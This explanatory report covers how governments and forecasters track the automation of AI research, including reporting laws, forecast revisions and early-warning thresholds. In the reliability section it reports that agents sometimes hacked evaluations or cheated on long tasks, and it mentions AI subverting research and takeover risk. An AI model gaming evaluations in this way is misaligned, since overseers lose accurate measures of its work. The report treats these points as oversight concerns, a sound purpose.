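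New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains nearly the same duties on internal use as California's law, but gives officials somewhat more power. A state office must agree before developers can submit summaries on any schedule other than quarterly, and it may share the summaries with other government bodies. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. From 2028, the office will publish an annual report that may include anything it considers relevant to frontier model safety. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the office can also make rules. New York could perhaps use that power to ask for figures on automation, but the Act doesn't require them.

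Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits can make a company's statements more trustworthy, but they reveal little about automation unless the company has to report on it.

The European Union comes closest to covering the subject. Its Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the EU AI Act. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider when looking for severe risks. But a model's ability to automate research doesn't show how much research it does. Disclosures also go directly to regulators, an approach that Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts with California's public reports.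 Founders Pledge, a charity adviser, describes the EU AI Office as the first regulator with binding enforcement powers over frontier AI, which it gained in August 2026.

The judgement from January therefore still holds for the public. Companies could now report on automation to some governments through a confidential channel, but they can comply without sending the most useful figures.

### Proposals for better reporting

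In a GovAI proposal, Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build systems for companies to report data confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals. They suggest starting with AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, the division of computing power, and the capital share of research spending. Confidentiality would make companies more willing to report commercially sensitive figures.

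Industry totals can hide a fast takeoff that begins at a single company. Suppose five companies of equal size each use 10% of their computing power for internal agents. If one of them raises its share to 50%, the industry-wide share rises only to 18%, which looks like gradual adoption. Officials would therefore need to see each company's figures. They could publish the industry-wide share and the highest share without naming the company, though with so few companies, competitors might guess which one it was.

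OpenAI says the law should require it and other companies to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly, and that it will keep publishing its own figures even without such a law. Regulators would need to define progress themselves, because otherwise each company could choose the definition that suited it.

In 2025, METR advised the US government to measure how far the leading developers had automated their research and how much they relied on AI. It has since published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk that developers lose control of their AI. Its staff also contributed to AEF-1, which METR (2025) describes as a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. A law could require developers to give evaluators access on those terms, so that evaluators no longer depended on an invitation.

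The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to require companies to be transparent about how they manage the risks of automated research. It also wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. Officials need people who can tell a real change in research speed from a change in how a company measures it, or confidential reports will go unused.

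Whistleblowers could reveal a gap between a company's public figures and its private ones. Daniel Kokotajlo called for more transparency when he left OpenAI, years before the company began publishing this kind of data. But SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report catastrophic danger or breaches of the law. An ordinary researcher who noticed that progress had tripled while the company was reporting a much smaller increase might not be protected. New York's Act has no whistleblower section. A better rule would protect anyone, including contractors, who told a regulator that an official figure was misleading.

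### Would legal duties make companies say less?

Staff currently tell METR in interviews what they think is slowing their research down, and OpenAI publishes rough figures with a warning that they are preliminary. If any of those figures could lead to a fine, lawyers would probably insist on publishing fewer of them, in blander wording. A company might stop measuring something to avoid having to report it.

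METR acknowledged part of this problem in *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* (2025). According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR accepted that disclosure could discourage developers from looking for risks and could leak information to competitors. It proposed sharing information in tiers, with some going only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

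Tiers help with leaks, but a company can still avoid bad news by choosing not to collect the data. To prevent that, every large developer would need a duty to record the same few quantities each month, as well as a duty to report them. California and New York already excuse mistaken statements that companies make reasonably and in good faith, and lawmakers could extend that protection to rough estimates.

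Developers can also stop disclosing information they once volunteered, as many have done with pretraining computation since 2024. A short list of required disclosures would guarantee a minimum while leaving companies free to publish more. A long list could do harm, because it would take up the time of the people who now produce the voluntary figures, and some of its definitions would be out of date within months.

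### How reliable is each kind of signal?

The grades below reflect only whether a figure means what it appears to mean and whether an outsider could catch a mistake in it. A figure with a high grade can still be useless for telling a fast takeoff from a slow one.

| Signal | Reliability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| National statistics | High | Agencies publish their methods, correct their estimates openly and have little stake in the result |
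| Company accounts filed with regulators | High | False figures carry legal penalties; run rates are looser and deserve only a medium grade |
| Benchmark scores of released models | Medium to high | Outsiders can repeat the tests, but training can inflate the scores and few questions remain hard |
| Time horizons | Medium for the trend, low for the newest models | Independent reanalysis supports the slope, but few tasks are long enough for the best models |
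| Outside assessments with internal access | Medium | Independent people see the best evidence, but readers can't check most of it |
| Company counts of code, agent use and completed tasks | Low to medium | Companies have detailed records but choose the definitions and the timing |
| Staff surveys | Low | People misjudge their own speed, and the questions keep changing |
| Internal computing shares and AI permissions | No grade yet | No leading company regularly publishes a full set of figures |

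Benchmarks and time horizons are less trustworthy because agents sometimes cheat on the tasks. METR found that in some apparently successful attempts at long tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. Evaluators who look only at the final score will count those attempts as successes, and evaluators will probably miss more cheating as agents get better at hiding it.

Outside assessments get a medium grade because the evaluator is relatively trustworthy but its work is hard to check. METR's judgement probably deserves more trust than any company's description of itself, because METR saw private evidence from several companies and has no product to sell. But if METR made a mistake in the redacted part of its analysis, hardly anyone outside METR and Anthropic could find it. A second evaluator with the same access would help more than a longer public report from METR.

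Company counts would be the easiest to improve. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to decide whether agents succeeded at their tasks. An outside evaluator could draw 200 of the agents' sessions at random, grade them by hand and publish only the success rate, which would be accurate to within about seven percentage points. Outsiders could compare that rate with the classifier's to see whether the classifier was lenient, and the company wouldn't have to make public what its researchers were working on. Repeating the check every few months would also show whether the classifier had become more lenient.

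## How do forecasters use the signals, and do the signals arrive in time?

Forecasters have to turn signals of very uneven quality into dates and probabilities. The AI Futures Project is the best-documented case, because it revised its forecast three times in 2026 and explained each change.

| Date | Main reason for the change | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Time horizons were growing faster | Automated Coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
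| 16 August | The team added uplift and revenue as methods | Slightly earlier |
| 10 November | METR assessed Anthropic | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

### A faster trend and a lower bar

In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the arrival of the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons. METR's new task set showed a faster trend, and newly tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had kept up with it. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

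Forecasters estimate the doubling time mostly from data, but they set the required horizon by judgement. A simple exponential shows roughly how much each matters. If the best AI starts with an 80% horizon of one hour and doubles it every 5.5 months, it reaches three working years after 69 months. Four-month doublings save 19 months, and lowering the requirement to one working year saves another 6. The project's own model is more complicated, but in this example about a quarter of the time saved comes from lowering the requirement, which rests on one forecaster's impression of one AI model.

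Besides the test results, the team considered revenue and the views of researchers at AI companies. Claude Code was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Some company researchers whom the team respected still expected automated research sooner than the team did. The team gave these researchers' views little weight because many other researchers disagreed, but didn't ignore them. If nobody at the companies had expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then.

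### Three methods, one set of guesses

By August, the team was unhappy relying on time horizons alone, because nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need or how sharply the trend would accelerate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added the extrapolations of coding uplift and revenue. Each forecaster then chose a weight for each method, and the model combined the three results. For example, if the methods gave a 40%, 60% and 20% chance of an Automated Coder by some date, and the weights were 50%, 25% and 25%, the combined chance would be 40%.

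The team gave uplift the most weight, partly because they expected it to grow more steadily with effective compute than time horizons do. Time horizons are easier to measure, and revenue is the least direct measure of coding ability.

Kokotajlo's three extrapolations gave similar dates, but they don't independently confirm one another, because he guessed the inputs for all of them. He didn't work out the results in his head first, but someone who expects automated coding around 2028 will tend to find inputs that lead to that date plausible. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs. A better test would have a different person apply each method, without seeing the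 others' results until everyone had finished.

Two of the three forecasters also adjusted the model's output because they distrusted it. Lifland added time for unknown mistakes. He had done the same in 2025, when an earlier model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone and he preferred 2030. Brendan Halstead thought a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and reduced it to 60%.

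### The November surprise

METR's report on Anthropic appeared less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted it as showing that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (METR had estimated that the pace of progress had doubled, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI, and 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7.) Even Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. If METR is right, the August methods had a large error even though they agreed with one another.

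The forecasters used several methods, and all now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
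| Extend staff reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Use Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming better software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the full model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

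For the last method, the team ran its old model, discarded every simulated future in which AI's contribution didn't match METR's estimate, and checked when the milestone arrived in the rest. This is a sensible way to use new evidence if the model is sound. But a model that gives an observation less than a 4% chance may be wrong, in which case the remaining simulations aren't reliable either. The team looked for an explanation of its error and reached no strong conclusions.

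The agreement between methods is again weaker than it looks, because several of them use data from Anthropic. The forecasts from those methods would all be too early if Anthropic's staff exaggerated their uplift and METR overestimated the company's acceleration.

Other forecasters also moved towards earlier dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, who argued for a slow takeoff in 2018, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, though many people remain sceptical. The AI Futures Project had not replaced its November forecast by 18 November, when it published a proposal for pacing AI development by reallocating computing power.

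### Grading reality against a scenario

The project's second method is to compare events with a detailed scenario written in advance. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how a fast takeoff might happen. For each number in the scenario, the team estimates the pace of actual progress relative to the predicted pace. If the scenario has a benchmark reaching a certain score in nine months and it takes twelve, the pace is 75%.

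*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), the first grading, put overall progress at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. The result depended on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions into categories gave 58% to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In August, the team put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%. It had also dropped some older predictions and changed how it measured uplift, so the two gradings aren't strictly comparable, and the higher figure may not mean that progress sped up.

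A pace converts easily into a date:

real time to a milestone = time in the scenario ÷ pace

The team calculated that progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would bring the Automated Coder in mid-2027. This implies that the scenario itself reaches that milestone about 20 months after its publication in April 2025. On that basis, a 90% pace gives February 2027 and a 70% pace gives late August 2027, so the choice of metrics and averaging method moves the date by about six months.

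The scenario's biggest numerical error was its forecast that AI would become a much more prominent concern in a particular public opinion survey, which hadn't happened. In its mid-2026 chapter, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority, but the team saw no sign of this. The scenario's leading company was secure against criminal hackers and insiders by then, whereas the team judged that Anthropic and OpenAI weren't yet secure against their own agents. The scenario was more accurate about coding automation and about China's lag behind the best American models, which it put at about six months and the team measured at about seven.

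Some of these predictions, such as whether a government merges its AI projects, are yes-or-no and have no speed, so giving the scenario 75% of the credit would make no sense. A single pace also assumes that everything in the scenario speeds up or slows down by the same amount. In August, AI's speed-up of software research was well behind most of the other measures, partly because the team had lowered its estimate of how large the speed-up was when the scenario began. In November, the team read METR's figures as putting AI's acceleration of progress five months ahead of the scenario. An average over benchmarks, company valuations and public opinion can look steady while the quantity that drives the takeoff rises sharply.

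*AI 2027* depicts AGI arriving in 2027, the single year its authors considered most likely, but their median forecasts were later. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace could therefore still be faster than some of them expected.

### A panel that expects 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, polled a panel in April and May 2026 and got much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those assuming it would happen this century, the median expert answered 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on other forecasting questions, answered 2047.

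The 2050 date is more fairly compared with a date for what the AI Futures Project calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. The Automated Coder is a worse match because it has to do only one job at one company. Beating top experts is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, though "virtually all" allows a few exceptions, unlike "every". Lifland and colleagues gave this AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. So the two groups' forecasts are about two decades apart even for similar milestones.

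The exact wording of the questions could still explain part of the gap. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the milestone was defined. Answers also changed a lot depending on whether respondents estimated the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year by which it would reach a given probability. People whose answers change that much probably haven't thought hard about the question.

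Definitions also affect the forecasts of people with short timelines. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, says that changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple a median forecast of a few years. Tripling a two-year forecast adds only four years, however. She defines full automation as the point when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed. That point would come after AI could barely keep research going on its own and before it could replace the staff with no loss of speed.

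The AI Futures Project assumes that progress is as fast as technically feasible, whereas some panel members may have allowed for regulation, war or a financial crash. The panel also answered six months before METR's report. If its members have since made the same revision as the AI Futures Project, their median has moved by a year or two, which would still leave most of the gap between the two forecasts.

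Most of the rest probably comes from different readings of the evidence. A METR (2025) study, with a different group of forecasters, shows how cautious such panels can be. The forecasters estimated how likely a threefold acceleration in effective compute would be if tests showed AI doing better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects. The median estimate was 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters. People who expect a fast takeoff would presumably see such test results as a sign that one was about to begin.

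Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk is about takeoff speed. Many people now expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. A panel could test this by asking the same people when they expect automated coding and when they expect the 2050 milestone. Answers of 2029 and 2050 would imply a slow takeoff, while answers of 2045 and 2050 would imply late automation followed by a fairly fast takeoff.

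### How old is a signal when it arrives?

Anthropic polled its staff in March 2026 about how much AI increased their output, and published the result, a fourfold uplift, in *When AI builds itself* in June. The AI Futures Project estimated that uplift minus 1 was doubling every 3.5 to 5 months. If the poll was accurate and growth continued at that rate, uplift had already reached 5.5 to 6.4 by the time the result was published.

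The table compares this delay with three others. The percentages show how much of a takeoff would pass between the time a situation exists and the time the public could first read about it.

| Signal | Date it describes | Date of publication | Delay | Share of a ten-month takeoff | Share of a five-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Up to 29 October | 5 November | 7 days | 2% | Under 1% |
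| Existence of Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February | 7 April | 42 days | 14% | 2% |
| Anthropic's staff poll | March | June | About 90 days | 30% | 5% |
| METR's view of Anthropic's July models | 15 July | 5 November | 113 days | 37% | 6% |

The seven-day delay in the first row understates how old the information is. METR compared the growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 with earlier growth, and a trend line through a year of data describes the pace around the middle of that year. If progress was still accelerating, the pace in late October was higher than the estimate. Shorter periods would give more current but noisier estimates.

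These delays matter little in a five-year takeoff, but in a ten-month takeoff, a government that learned about the poll after three months and took another four to agree on a response would have three months left to carry it out. Even shorter takeoffs are possible. The AI Futures Project's model produces some so short that Halstead imposed a six-month minimum on a quarter of his simulations, to allow for bottlenecks the model leaves out.

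A delayed signal can still be useful if it changes long before the takeoff starts. In August, Kokotajlo's simple uplift calculation put the Automated Coder 15 to 21 months away, so a three-month publication delay was tolerable. The greater danger is that the estimated lead time can shrink quickly. That month, Kokotajlo also gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, about 28 months away. By November, he and his colleagues expected it in 2027, less than 14 months away, so the expected warning time had fallen by half in three months.

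Interpreting the evidence took very little of that time, since the AI Futures Project published its revision five days after METR's report. But forecasters can miss figures that are already public. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before he wrote about METR's findings. Regular updates help only if they are frequent enough. The project's spring and summer forecasts were four and a half months apart, roughly one doubling of uplift, because the team was busy with other work.

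### Thresholds set in advance

Changing a law or a research programme is harder than changing a forecast, so people who decide what to do only after seeing a worrying figure will be tempted to wait for the next one. Setting a threshold in advance commits them to act when the indicator reaches a particular level.

The best current example for AI research is the twofold threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, the threshold covers progress Anthropic expects as well as progress it observes, so the company can act on a forecast.

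But the threshold did not produce a clear public warning. The policy sets a number but leaves Anthropic to judge whether it has crossed it. METR thinks the July models may already have crossed the threshold, but nearly four months after those models, outsiders still had to decide for themselves whether Anthropic had passed it.

A more useful threshold would specify whose figure counts and what happens when it arrives. It should also depend on something people don't already expect in both fast and slow takeoff. In the 2025 study, METR's forecasters said their views wouldn't change much if AI beat people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, because many of them already expected that by 2027. Success on month-long projects would have changed their views more.

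The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are assumptions. A governance researcher has begun a two-year study of how legislatures should amend AI audit laws. If the Automated Coder is close, an emergency plan for a government office would be more useful. The plan would take three months to write. The researcher allows three more months for delays in publication and two weeks to check the figure and hand over the old project, so the signal must come 6.5 months before the Automated Coder. Using Kokotajlo's endpoint, a coding uplift of 20, the calculation is:

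trigger = 1 + (20 − 1) ÷ 2^(6.5 ÷ doubling time in months)

The trigger is an uplift of 8.7 if the doubling time is 5 months and 6.2 if it is 3.5 months. The researcher chooses 6 to be safe and writes a dated note:

- **Switch** to the emergency plan within two weeks if a leading AI company publishes a staff survey with a median coding uplift of 6 or more, including the question's wording and the sample size.
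- **Switch** also if an outside evaluator with internal access puts the speed-up in AI progress at 2.5 or more at any company.
- **Return** to the audit study if two later surveys in a row give less than 4 and no evaluator's estimate is above 2.

The results of Anthropic's October emoji polls are well above the trigger, but the note excludes them because the polls covered more than coding. Another forecaster could reasonably include them and switch immediately. Either way, forecasters should decide which polls count before seeing the next one, because it is easy to find fault with a survey whose result is inconvenient.

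The researcher can justify switching plans before being sure that a fast takeoff is coming. If switching needlessly would waste three months, and failing to switch when necessary would make nine months of work useless, switching is worthwhile once the chance of needing to switch exceeds 3 ÷ (3 + 9), or 25%. A government considering an expensive and irreversible measure would need a much higher probability, so it should set a later trigger for that measure and an earlier one for cheap preparations, such as hiring staff and drafting legal orders.
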